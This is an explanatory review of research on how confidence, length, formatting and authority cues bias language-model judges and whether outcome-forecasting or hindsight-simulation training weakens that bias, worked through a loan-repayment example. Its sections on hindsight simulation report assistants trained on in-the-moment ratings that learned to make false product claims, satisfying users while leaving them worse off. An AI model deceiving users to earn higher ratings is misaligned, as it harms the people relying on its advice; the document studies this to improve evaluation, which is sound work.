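# How confident, fluent or authoritative advice affects the outcomes that language-model judges predict

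## What an outcome-predicting judge does and which surface cues are at issue

A language-model judge is a language model that scores another model's answer or chooses between several answers. The other model, which gives the advice, is called the assistant. Researchers began using judges because most of what people ask an assistant has no answer key. Older automatic measures such as BLEU compare a text with a reference text, and Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, note that this fails when many answers would be valid. Human raters can handle such questions, but they are expensive and do not scale, so developers use a model instead.

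In pointwise judging, the model reads one answer and returns a score. A typical prompt, from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), instructs the judge to rate a response from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to return only the number. In pairwise judging, the model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. Researchers disagree about which method is more reliable. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) mostly use pairwise judging, arguing that a score given without a reference answer is easily swayed by context. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that features unrelated to quality mislead pairwise judges more than pointwise ones.

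Scores of this kind also train assistants. A reward model is a model trained on preferences that gives each answer a single number, and training then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher numbers. In the "discriminative" design, as *RRC* (2026) describes it, a final layer turns the model's internal representation of question and answer into that number. Developers fit the model to pairs in which a rater preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, write as

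$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w)+\exp r(x,y_l)}$$

where $x$ is the question and $r$ the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. Nothing in the formula records why the rater preferred it. If raters like confident answers, the fitted score will tend to rise with confidence.

A judge that works from a prompt can supply the reward instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, set out the common recipe for open-ended questions. The judge checks an answer $o$ against $K$ criteria, each with a weight $w_k$, and returns a verdict $z_k$ of true or false on each. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

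$$r(x,o) = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k \,\mathbb{I}[z_k = \text{True}]}{\sum_{k} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Suppose debt advice is graded on whether it compares interest rates (weight 3), checks for fees (weight 2) and is clearly explained (weight 1). An answer that compares rates and is clearly explained but doesn't check for fees scores 4/6, or 0.67.

Zhang and colleagues feed this number to a training algorithm called GRPO, which draws several answers to the same question (eight in their experiments) and reinforces each one according to how its reward compares with the others'. Because only the relative rewards matter, a small bonus for a confident tone can determine which answers are reinforced when the eight are otherwise equal. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes more generally that the training loop can amplify even small systematic scoring biases.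 The same bonus can also affect which answer is delivered without any training, through best-of-N selection, in which a system writes N answers and delivers only the one that the judge scores highest. A judge's accuracy also doesn't fully determine what an assistant learns from it. Zhang and colleagues found that training on ratings from 0 to 10 produced better assistants than training on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate.

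### From the better answer to what happens next

All of these judges answer the ordinary question of how good an answer is, or which of two answers is better. The outcome question is what happens to the user who receives the answer, and a judge's reply to it is an outcome forecast.

Interest in predicting outcomes comes from criticism of training on user ratings. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object that current training relies on what users like in the moment and assumes that this tracks what benefits them later. *Position* (2026) calls for training signals that reward downstream results, such as reduced regret. But regret takes months to appear, and Denton and colleagues concede that diary studies and panels, the established ways of following people over time, scale poorly. The practical substitute is to have a model predict the outcome, and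 Liang and colleagues base a training method on such simulated outcomes.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, come close to asking a judge directly to predict outcomes. They define the safety of advice by the harm it may do a particular user "when acted upon". Their judge, OpenAI's o3, rates how likely harm is, how severe it would be and how adequate the answer's safeguards are, and combines these into a score from 1 to 7. One test question is how to decide between paying off debt and investing. The judge gave answers to this question about 5 ("safe") when it had no information about the user, but gave the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user.

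The size of that drop is somewhat doubtful. The prompt with the profile allowed the judge to take a point off for highly vulnerable users, so part of the gap may come directly from the instructions, and Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the scores against human experts on any scale. They trust the direction of the drop more than its size. The direction is unsurprising, since advice about debt that is sound for one household can ruin another.

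Any example therefore has to specify the user's circumstances. Suppose a user owes 10,000 dollars on an interest-only loan at 9 per cent, with one year left to run and no fee for early repayment. The user also has 25,000 dollars in a savings account that pays 3 per cent, and asks an assistant whether to repay the loan now. Repaying saves 900 dollars in interest and gives up 300 dollars of interest on the savings. So the right advice is to repay, which leaves the user 600 dollars better off at the end of the year than following the wrong advice, which is to keep the loan.

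Either piece of advice can be confident ("Repay it now, you will certainly come out ahead") or hedged ("Repaying it now is probably better, though I can't be sure"). The two versions of the right advice form a matched pair, meaning that they give the same advice and differ in only one surface cue. The two versions of the wrong advice form another.

A forecast of this user's year involves three steps. The user decides whether to follow the advice. The world responds to that decision: the loan closes, or it goes on costing 9 per cent. Then a person or a model rates the result. With $a$ for the advice, $d$ for the decision, $s$ for the situation that results and $u$ for the rating, the forecast is

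$$F(a) = \sum_d P(d \mid a) \sum_s P(s \mid d)\, u(s)$$

The advice appears only in $P(d \mid a)$, the chance of each decision. Once the user has repaid the loan, the gain is 600 dollars however the assistant phrased the recommendation. (If the rating also covers how the user feels about having trusted the assistant, phrasing could matter there too. For the bank balance it doesn't.)

*ShiJianBench* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds these steps as separate parts for investment advice. A simulated investor, tuned against the aggregate behaviour of 7,199 real users, consults an advisor model and ends each day by trading or deciding to hold. Recorded returns on Chinese funds from 2021 to 2026 then determine what the portfolio earns. The evaluation subtracts from this what the same simulated investor earned on the same market history without an advisor. Accurate, personalised and compliant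 answers did not necessarily bring proportionally better results for the investor, which is some reason to think that the ordinary question and the outcome question can have different answers.

In that design the market's response comes from recorded data. A judge that answers the outcome question from a single prompt has no recorded response to rely on. The simulator is the model that writes or scores the predicted consequences. When the judge is its own simulator, one model predicts the decision, the consequence and the rating in a single run of text, with the wording of the advice in its input throughout. The formula keeps the wording out of $P(s \mid d)$ and $u(s)$, but the model's estimates of both may still depend on it.

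How much the wording should affect the forecast depends on the follow rate, the share of users who act on the advice. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 80 per cent of users follow the confident version of the right advice, 60 per cent follow the hedged version, and everyone else keeps the loan. The average user then ends up 480 dollars ahead after the confident version and 360 dollars ahead after the hedged one, so a judge should forecast a difference of 120 dollars. If it forecasts 300 dollars instead, the extra 180 dollars is carry-over, which means that the surface cue changes the forecast by more than it would change the real outcome.

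### Four families of cue

A surface cue is a feature of how advice is presented that can change without changing what the advice says. Zhou and colleagues list twelve biases in judges, four of which correspond to the cues here: assertiveness, length, beauty and authority. They illustrate each by adding it to the false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The same cues can be added to the wrong loan advice.

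| Cue | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A tone of certainty replaces hedging | "Undoubtedly, you should keep the loan." |
| Length and fluency | More words, or smoother ones, with no more information | "Having looked with care at every side of your position, one comes to the view that you should keep the loan." |
| Formatting | Headings, bold type, bullet points | The heading "Analysis summary" in bold, and under it "Keep the loan" |
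| Authority | Citations, credentials, named experts | "According to the *Handbook of Household Debt* (vol. 4), you should keep the loan." (No such book need exist.) |

Some of these cues are more superficial than others. Bold type adds nothing to the case for keeping a loan, but a hedge conveys something about how likely the advice is to be right, a genuine citation gives the reader something to check, and longer answers often contain more information. Experimenters therefore have to design each change so that it alters the cue but not the substance of the advice. Ye and colleagues had a language model lengthen an answer or insert a made-up book reference into it, and required that the change preserve the answer's meaning as far as possible and not affect its correctness.

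### Bias and error

A judge can prefer the wrong loan advice for two quite different reasons, and Zhou and colleagues supply notation that keeps them apart. Let $I$ be the instruction, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of answers and $C$ the context of the judgement, such as a remark that most people prefer one of the answers. Let $Q(I,R_i)$ be the task-related quality of answer $R_i$. Ideally the verdict $J$ depends on quality alone:

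$$J(I,\mathcal{R},C) = f(\{Q(I,R_i)\})$$

In practice each answer also has attributes $Z_i$ that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone, length and layout, and these can enter as well:

$$J(I,\mathcal{R},C) = f(\{Q(I,R_i)\},\{Z_i\},C)$$

The judge is biased when changes in $Z$ or $C$ systematically change its verdict while $Q$ stays fixed. It makes an error when it misjudges $Q$ itself because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. In one of the paper's examples, a judge prefers an answer that gives 7 as the square root of 36, for reasons unrelated to tone or layout.

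In the loan case, a judge makes an error if it favours keeping the loan because it gets the interest arithmetic wrong. It is biased if it picks "repay" when both answers are plainly worded but switches to "keep the loan" once that answer begins with "Undoubtedly". Earlier work often did not distinguish the two. Ye and colleagues list "fallacy oversight", a failure to notice bad logic in an answer, among their biases, but Zhou and colleagues reclassify it as error. The distinction matters in practice because a judge with better arithmetic may still be swayed by "Undoubtedly".

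To separate bias from error, Zhou and colleagues take the pairs that a judge gets right before they add the cue and calculate the share that it gets wrong afterwards. If a judge is right on 80 pairs out of 100 and gets 8 of those 80 wrong once the worse answer sounds more assertive, its bias sensitivity rate is 10 per cent. This removes most of the error, but a judge whose verdicts vary from one call to the next will still get some pairs wrong by chance, so they also count the flips from wrong to right. For most of the cues, the claim that $Q$ stayed fixed depends on a check by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had to agree with the original human preference after the rewriting.

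The definition needs to be amended for outcome forecasts. Confidence belongs in $Z$ when the judge is asked which answer is better. But when the judge is asked what will happen to the user, confidence can affect the outcome through the follow rate, so a forecast that changes while $Q$ stays fixed isn't necessarily biased. It is biased only to the extent of the carry-over. The definition of error doesn't change. For example, a judge that miscalculates the interest will forecast the wrong year for the user whatever the tone of the advice.

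There are three views of how surface cues affect a judge that predicts outcomes instead of scoring the advice. The first is that the cues carry over, so a model that scores confident advice higher will also predict better results for the user who receives it. The second is that predicting outcomes weakens the cues, because a judge that has to work out what the user does and what follows from it has to consider the substance of the advice. The third is that part of the cues' effect is justified, since presentation changes whether people follow advice and sometimes indicates whether the advice is right.

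## The case that surface cues carry over into outcome forecasts

Surface cues could carry over into outcome forecasts because the simulator is usually the same kind of language model as the judge, sometimes the same one, and it reads the same advice in the same words. Liang and colleagues, for instance, used a single model, Llama-3.1-70B, to play the user, simulate what followed from the user's choice and rate the result. Suppose a model scores "Undoubtedly, you should keep the loan" higher than the same advice worded plainly. Predicting the user's bank balance instead may lead the model to rely on other information, but it need not remove the model's sensitivity to "Undoubtedly".

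When one model writes the whole forecast, its estimates of the situation $s$ and the rating $u$ can depend on the advice $a$ as well as on the user's decision $d$:

$$\hat F(a) = \sum_d \hat P(d \mid a) \sum_s \hat P(s \mid d, a)\, \hat u(s, a)$$

where the hats mark the model's own estimates. Liang and colleagues state the requirement that this breaks: the impression that a conversation leaves on the user should change the predicted future only by changing what the user does. They point out that a developer can meet the requirement by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. A judge that forecasts everything from one prompt can't do this, because it needs the advice to predict the decision.

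### Where a cue can enter the forecast

**Confident claims taken as facts.** The confident version of the wrong loan advice might read "Keep the loan, you will certainly come out ahead." That advice includes a claim about the outcome the simulator has to predict. If the prompt gives both interest rates, the simulator can work out that the claim is false. But users often leave such details out. If this user hadn't mentioned that the savings pay only 3 per cent, the assistant's claim might be the best evidence in the prompt about how the user's finances will look at the end of the year.

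Models that play users accept false claims they can't check. In the shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues, the assistant could see a table of product features and the simulated user could not. An assistant trained on ratings from the end of the conversation told a user who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. During this training, the ratings rose while the real value of the users' choices fell. An invented feature is a change in substance rather than a surface cue, so it remains conjecture that a confident tone has the same effect on a simulator when the stated facts are unchanged.

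A simulator may assume that the user follows the advice and carries it out without trouble. There is fairly good evidence that simulated users are too cooperative. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which models playing users wrote more predictable and cooperative messages than people do, and notes that developers still train assistants against such models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that customer-service agents succeeded on 63.6 per cent of tasks with human customers and on up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at the start and kept cooperating when the agent made errors.

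*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones who were spending their own money. It uses 2,790 conversations between a sales agent (itself a language model) and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to some point and had it write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages were on average 0.09 points closer to a purchase than the real ones for customers who eventually bought, and 0.40 points closer for those who never did. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of messages and simulated ones in 13.5 per cent. The simulated non-buyers didn't buy, but they kept considering the offer when real ones said "not now" and stopped replying.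 Telling the simulator that it could lose interest reduced the average error to about a fifth, but hardly changed the difference between buyers and non-buyers.

Simulated users who follow advice too often produce carry-over only if they also respond to tone more strongly than real users do. At the invented follow rates of 80 per cent for the confident version of the right advice and 60 per cent for the hedged version, the forecasts should differ by 120 dollars. If every simulated user follows both versions, the simulator forecasts a gain of 600 dollars for each, so tone has no effect. If 95 per cent follow the confident version and 60 per cent the hedged one, the forecasts differ by 210 dollars, and the extra 90 dollars are carry-over.

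Chen has one result suggesting that surface cues carry over into outcome forecasts. After a sales pitch, 75 per cent of simulated customers deliberated, compared with 45 per cent of real ones, so pitching looks more effective in simulation than it is. But simulated non-buyers deliberated more than real ones in general, and a pitch changes what the agent says as well as how it says it.

Another comparison with real users suggests that carry-over may be limited. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) takes real chatbot conversations, has models write the user's next message and compares it with what the user wrote. Whether the assistant challenged or endorsed the user's position affected pushback from the main simulator, a GPT model, far less than it affected pushback from real users. In an exploratory analysis, the simulator's objections depended much more on whether the assistant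 was wrong. A simulated borrower like this would dispute "keep the loan" however confidently the assistant put it, because the model can do the arithmetic, but a real borrower might not dispute it. That would limit carry-over for advice that the model can check, but introduce a different error in the predicted follow rate. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users, so the result depends a good deal on the choice of model.

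Language models learn by predicting how texts continue. In case studies and advice columns, expert-sounding advice plausibly comes before a good result more often than it does in life, since few people write up ordinary failures. A model might therefore predict a good year after "Undoubtedly, you should keep the loan", even though the advice makes no claim about the year. This is conjecture, and even the direction of the effect is unclear, because novels and financial journalism contain many confident advisers whose clients lose everything. A test would keep the decision in the prompt the same ("the user kept the loan") and vary only the tone of the advice before it.

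In the method of Liang and colleagues, the rater uses both the simulated outcome and the earlier conversation, and so still sees any polish in the advice. The study did not isolate how that polish affects the rating of a given outcome. Its human participants did lower their ratings of the badly trained assistant after they learned the outcome, so the conversation did not completely override it. But those outcomes were clear, because the product either met the buyer's requirement or didn't. A loss of 600 dollars over a year is easier to attribute to reasonable caution when the rater also sees a well-argued recommendation.

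### How a cue changes the judge's internal state

Carry-over would be more likely if a cue left a trace inside the model that could also affect its answers to other questions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for such a trace. They took one answer to each of 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made a favourable and an adverse version of it for each of seven cues. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Human raters checked samples for six of the cues and found the altered answers about equal in quality to the originals.

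Llama-3.1-8B, the judge that Xu and colleagues studied most closely, gave the unaltered answers 5.84 on average. Its average score changed as follows:

| Cue | Favourable form | Change | Adverse form | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | Note: "carefully revised" | +0.77 | Note: "raw AI output" | −0.57 |
| Tone | Scholarly vocabulary | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |
| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
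| Authority | Plausible academic citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers | −0.79 |
| Claimed source | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Author's identity | Well-regarded group | −0.19 | Badly regarded group | −0.94 |
| Other reviewers | Most approved | −0.46 | Most disapproved | −1.56 |

In all seven judges, adverse cues lowered scores much more than favourable cues raised them. The gap between the two effects was smallest in GPT-4.1, where adverse cues lowered scores by 0.36 points on average. If forecasts follow the same pattern, polishing the loan advice will improve the predicted outcome only a little, while signs of weakness will worsen it much more. A judge might predict a worse year for the user because the correct advice to repay is marked "citation needed". None of the seven cues is hedging, so the table doesn't show how a hedged recommendation would compare with a confident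 one.

Xu and colleagues then examined the judge's hidden state, the long list of numbers that a language model passes from one layer to the next, at the last position before the score. From this state, a classifier could tell answers with adverse cues from the originals almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), even where the score hadn't changed. This helps the carry-over view, because a cue that doesn't alter one verdict could still leave a trace that alters the answer to a different question. But the trace isn't very surprising, since the model has just read the words, and the model may not use it.

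To find out whether the trace affects scores, they collected pairs in which an adverse cue had cost at least two points and estimated the direction $v$ in which the cue moved the hidden state $h$. They then added this direction to the state for an unaltered answer,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength, and let the model continue. The judge scored the answer as if the cue were there. With the direction for "most reviewers disapproved", the scores shifted by 3.43 points, compared with 0.31 for random directions of the same strength. (The researchers tuned $\alpha$ to get a large shift, so 3.43 isn't the natural size of the effect.) Subtracting the direction from answers that did carry the cue removed between 52 and 62 per cent of the shift for the three cues they tested.

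The direction $v$ may represent a low score and have little to do with the cue. Xu and colleagues checked this by substituting the directions of other cues. For the disapproving reviewers, the shift fell from 3.43 points to 1.38, which is still far above the shift from random directions. So the direction appears to be partly shared by all the cues and partly specific to each. The shared part may only lower scores on a quality scale, in which case it would have no obvious bearing on a predicted bank balance. Carry-over is more likely to depend on the specific part. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to move scores, and leave open whether cues normally move scores through it. The steering results also come from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and the larger judges were on the whole less sensitive to the cues.

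### Reasons written to fit the verdict

If a judge writes out its reasons, a reader might notice when it is rewarding tone. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested whether those reasons depend on the evidence or on the cue. Five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, most of them paraphrases of the same content by a single model. Two people checked the pairs for 100 documents, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. The researchers then rewrote one summary in each pair in a more assertive tone without changing its facts.

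When the judges gave a direct verdict with a short explanation, the assertive tone moved between 4 and 11 per cent of verdicts towards the rewritten summary, depending on the judge. Between 48 and 67 per cent of the explanations used language that matched the cue. The shift was slightly larger, at 8 to 14 per cent, when the judges were told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency lead judges to over-reward an assertive tone. Explanations sometimes changed even when the verdict stayed the same.

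In a third procedure, the judge first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries from those notes alone and could not change the notes. The shift fell to 2 per cent or less, and cue-matching explanations fell to between 18 and 26 per cent. This fits the idea that reasons constrain a verdict better when the judge has to commit to them first. However, judges under this procedure called most pairs ties. That was correct for these pairs, but it doesn't show how well the procedure would work if one summary were better.

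These results are rough, because Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and they cover only summaries. In a companion test, the researchers labelled the summaries as the work of a language model or of older software. Judges giving direct verdicts favoured the summary labelled as the language model's, but their verdicts didn't follow the labels when the researchers swapped them. Something other than the labels must therefore have influenced at least some of the verdicts.

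A forecast can contain the same kind of justification in the form of a story. Suppose a judge reads the confident advice to keep the loan and writes that the user keeps all 25,000 dollars in savings, pays cash when the car breaks down in spring, avoids credit-card debt and ends the year relieved. The judge then predicts a good outcome. Each event is plausible, and the story doesn't mention the tone of the advice. It also leaves out that a user who had repaid the loan would still have had 15,000 dollars for the car. The judge could have described many other years, and a slight lean towards a good outcome may be enough to determine which one it writes.

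A reader can check a reason given for preferring a summary against the summary itself, but can check a forecast only against the facts of the case, because the predicted events haven't happened yet. When a forecast has to include the 900 dollars of interest on the loan and the 300 dollars earned on the savings, the judge has little room to make the advice look better than it is. Advice about a career or a difficult relationship involves few such numbers, so the judge can make almost any predicted outcome look reasonable. Tapwal and colleagues don't test any of this on forecasts, but they cite earlier work in which models relied on a hint to answer a question and left the hint out of their written reasoning, which is at least the same kind of failure.

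### Verdicts on answers are not forecasts

The most serious objection to the carry-over view is that its best evidence comes from judgments of text, not forecasts of outcomes. Xu and colleagues asked judges to rate answers, and Tapwal and colleagues asked them to choose between summaries.

The difference matters because presentation can reasonably count as part of quality. The standard prompt that Xu and colleagues used told the judge to be strict and to rate the response from 1 to 10, without defining a good response. Tapwal and colleagues listed fluency among the criteria. A judge that responds to tone under these prompts is partly following instructions. Predicting the user's bank balance a year from now doesn't call for assessing presentation, and a model that grades an answer higher because it contains "Undoubtedly" may still subtract 300 from 900 correctly. The hidden-state directions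 also come from the moment before a quality score, and Xu and colleagues didn't test whether adding them would change a prediction in dollars.

The objection is weaker against outcome prompts that don't ask for a balance. A prompt that asks how satisfied the user will be, or how well things will turn out on a scale from 1 to 10, requires no calculation and is much closer to the questions on which judges have already shown sensitivity to surface cues.

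## The case that predicting outcomes weakens the cues

Someone who rates the loan advice on the day the user receives it has to guess how the year will go, and the advice influences that guess. "Keep the loan, you will certainly come out ahead" makes a good year seem more likely. Someone who rates the same advice a year later can check the bank statements instead. If confident advice earns high ratings mainly because it makes people expect good results, showing raters the actual results should remove most of its advantage.

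Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. It is meant to replace foresight feedback, which consists of ratings given before the consequences are known. Training on such ratings rewards an assistant for raising expectations, whether or not they are later met. Liang and colleagues explain the false claims about 8K resolution this way. Collecting ratings after the event would remove the incentive, but real people would first have to act on bad advice. In hindsight simulation, a language model predicts the consequences instead, and the rater sees the prediction before rating the advice.

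### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose the conversation with the assistant ends at time $k$. From then on the user makes decisions $d_t$ in a world whose state is $s_t$, and each step brings a reward $r$. The value of the whole sequence is

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, d_t)$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, and $N$ is how many steps ahead the sum runs. Let $EU(s,z)$ be the expected value of this sum, given the state of the world $s$ when the conversation ends and the user's state of mind $z$. The state of mind includes what the user now believes, and it belongs in the formula because it affects what the user does next.

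A rater at the end of the conversation doesn't know $s$ and has to rely on a belief $b$ about it, which depends on $z$. This gives the foresight value:

$$V_{\text{fore}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

In hindsight simulation, the simulator supplies the state of the world. If $w$ is the information that the simulator works from and $P_W$ its prediction, the expected hindsight value is

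$$V_{\text{hind}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W(\cdot \mid w)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The two formulas differ only in where $s$ comes from. In the loan case, $s$ includes the two interest rates and the absence of a fee for early repayment. The advice can change what the user believes about these facts, but it can change what the simulator predicts about them only if it is part of $w$. The argument therefore requires the predicted state of the world to be independent of the text of the advice.

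Suppose a user who has decided to keep the loan is 90 per cent sure that this is right after the confident advice, and 60 per cent sure after the hedged advice. If the user expects to gain 600 dollars by being right and lose 600 by being wrong, the foresight value is 480 dollars after the confident version and 120 dollars after the hedged one, so tone alone adds 360 dollars. A simulator that works from the actual interest rates predicts a loss of 600 dollars in both cases.

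The independence condition has a more attractive consequence when users are still deciding. Suppose again that 80 per cent of users follow the confident version and 60 per cent the hedged one, but that the advice is now wrong and everyone who ignores it repays the loan. The average user loses 480 dollars after the confident version and 360 dollars after the hedged version, so a forecast that satisfies the condition is 120 dollars lower for the confident version. Adding "Undoubtedly" would therefore raise the forecast when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong, whereas a judge biased towards the word itself would reward it in both cases.

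However, independence doesn't make a forecast accurate. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, it protects against bias but doesn't reduce error. A simulator that mistakenly puts the savings rate at 10 per cent will predict 1,000 dollars of interest on the savings against 900 dollars on the loan, so it will predict that users do better by keeping the loan. Liang and colleagues argue that such inaccuracies give the assistant no reason to manipulate anyone, because they don't depend on what the assistant writes. That seems right, but the assistant would still learn to recommend keeping the loan, and to recommend it confidently, because more users would then follow advice that the simulator wrongly predicts will pay off.

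### How the training works

The main experiments take place in an imaginary online shop. Each product has a price and eight features, and each feature is present, absent or unspecified. The assistant's prompt lists these facts for three products. The customer's prompt contains one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and usually a preference for the lowest price. Two other settings follow the same scheme, with the assistant recommending restaurants in one and online courses in the other. Restaurant features include the freshness of the fish and the source of the beef, and course features include a certificate and career support.

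The customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, asks the assistant about the three products, reasons in writing, and then buys one of them or nothing. It then learns whether the purchase meets the requirement. It repeats this process with a second shop and decides which shop gave the better service. In the control condition, the customer compares the shops without learning how the purchases turned out.

Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each assistant and trained on 10,000 of them in two ways. With PPO, they fitted a reward model to the comparisons and then reinforced new answers that it scored highly. With DPO, they trained the assistant directly on the comparisons.

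The customer normally learns only about the product it bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. They also tried oracle hindsight, in which the customer learns about all the products, and found little difference between the two.

To measure whether customers were better off, they gave each visit a true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a product with the feature scores 1 if the customer doesn't care about price. Otherwise, it scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer who cares about price needs 8K resolution, and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

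### Results in simulation

For Llama-2-7B as the assistant, the results were as follows. Liang and colleagues rescaled satisfaction so that both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training | What the rater knew | Simulator | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Conversation only | None | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | +0.12 |
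| DPO | Conversation only | None | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Conversation and simulated outcome | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | +0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 is very bad. Only a purchase without the required feature scores below zero, so at least 71 per cent of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their one absolute requirement, and almost all of them left satisfied. A utility of +0.18 is much better but not high. An assistant could reach it with 59 good purchases and 41 bad ones per hundred customers, or by putting 82 customers off buying anything and serving the other 18 well.

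PPO did worse than DPO when the rater knew only the conversation, perhaps because PPO keeps searching for new answers that the reward model scores highly. With simulated outcomes, the two methods reached the same utility.

The third row is the most interesting for outcome forecasts because the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, simulated the outcomes. It predicted them less accurately than the larger model, yet utility still rose from −0.71 to +0.12. The difference between +0.12 and +0.18 may be chance, given the uncertainties that Liang and colleagues report (0.041 and 0.025). These results are roughly what the theory predicts if the simulator's mistakes are unrelated to what the assistant wrote.

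The training also affected other tasks. On a benchmark that asks a model to recognise invented claims in answers to questions, Llama-3-8B was right 57 per cent of the time before training, 50 per cent after training on ratings of the conversation alone, and 58 per cent after hindsight training. In the final version of the paper (July 2026), Liang and colleagues report that hindsight training did better than ordinary training in all three settings, including restaurants and courses.

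### Results with people

A simulated customer might be satisfied or disappointed in ways that people aren't, so Liang and colleagues ran a study with 200 participants. Each participant went through one of ten shopping scenarios with one of two assistants. Both were Llama-3-8B models trained with DPO, one on ratings of the conversation alone and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and saw answers the assistant had generated in advance. They then bought a product or left, and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, all participants rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which the study counted as regret.

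| Measure | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they learned the outcome. This is good evidence that foresight feedback can miss large differences in the value of advice. Early ratings were correlated with true utility only for the assistant with hindsight training.

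The study is smaller than it looks from the number of participants. In each scenario, everyone who asked the same assistant the same question read the same answer, so the comparison covers only ten sets of answers from each assistant. Still, the effects are large and appeared in most scenarios.

A separate check compared the model that played the customer with human participants, 30 for each of ten scenarios. The model's shop preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its action matched people's 95 per cent of the time. These results are more encouraging than comparisons between simulated and real customers in other settings. However, the majority preference doesn't show how much individuals disagreed, and no participant was spending their own money.

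### Do the experiments show that tone matters less?

They show it only indirectly, because the assistants differed in what they claimed as well as how they said it. In the human study, the rate of false statements was 80 per cent with ordinary training and zero with hindsight training. That alone could account for the difference in utility. A customer who wrongly believes that a television has 8K resolution will be disappointed whether or not the assistant sounded certain. To isolate tone, the study would have needed matched pairs of assistants that make the same false claim, with only one sounding sure.

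It is also unclear whether Liang and colleagues left the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, because their appendix contains the rater's prompts but not the simulator's. The simulated outcomes probably drew on the table of product facts in some way, since training taught the assistant to describe the products truthfully. If the simulator had relied on the assistant's claims, it would have tended to repeat them, and training would have kept rewarding false claims. If it had seen neither the conversation nor the product facts, it could only have guessed which television had 8K resolution, and guesses are unlikely to have taught the assistant to be truthful.

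If so, shopping is an easy case, because the table shows whether the purchase met the requirement, regardless of what happens later. The loan is nearly as easy when the user states both interest rates. But someone who asks whether to leave a secure job for a start-up can't provide similar data about what will happen there, so the simulator may have little information except the assistant's description of the start-up's prospects.

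The advice may affect the rating even where it doesn't affect the predicted outcome, because the rater can still use both conversations. Human participants in the check on the simulated customer had to consider "both your shopping experience and the item you ultimately purchased". Because the outcomes are close to binary, two shops will often lead to equally good or equally bad purchases, and the rater can then distinguish them only by their conversations.

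The formula for fitting a reward model gives a rough idea of how much a confident tone could matter. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a good outcome is worth 3 points to the rater and a confident tone half a point. When only one shop leads to a good purchase, the rater picks that shop at least 92 per cent of the time, even if the other one sounds more confident. When both purchases turn out equally well, the rater picks the more confident shop 62 per cent of the time. The reward model learns from both kinds of comparison, so it will give some credit for confidence, but much less than for a good outcome, which fits the view that outcomes weaken the cues.

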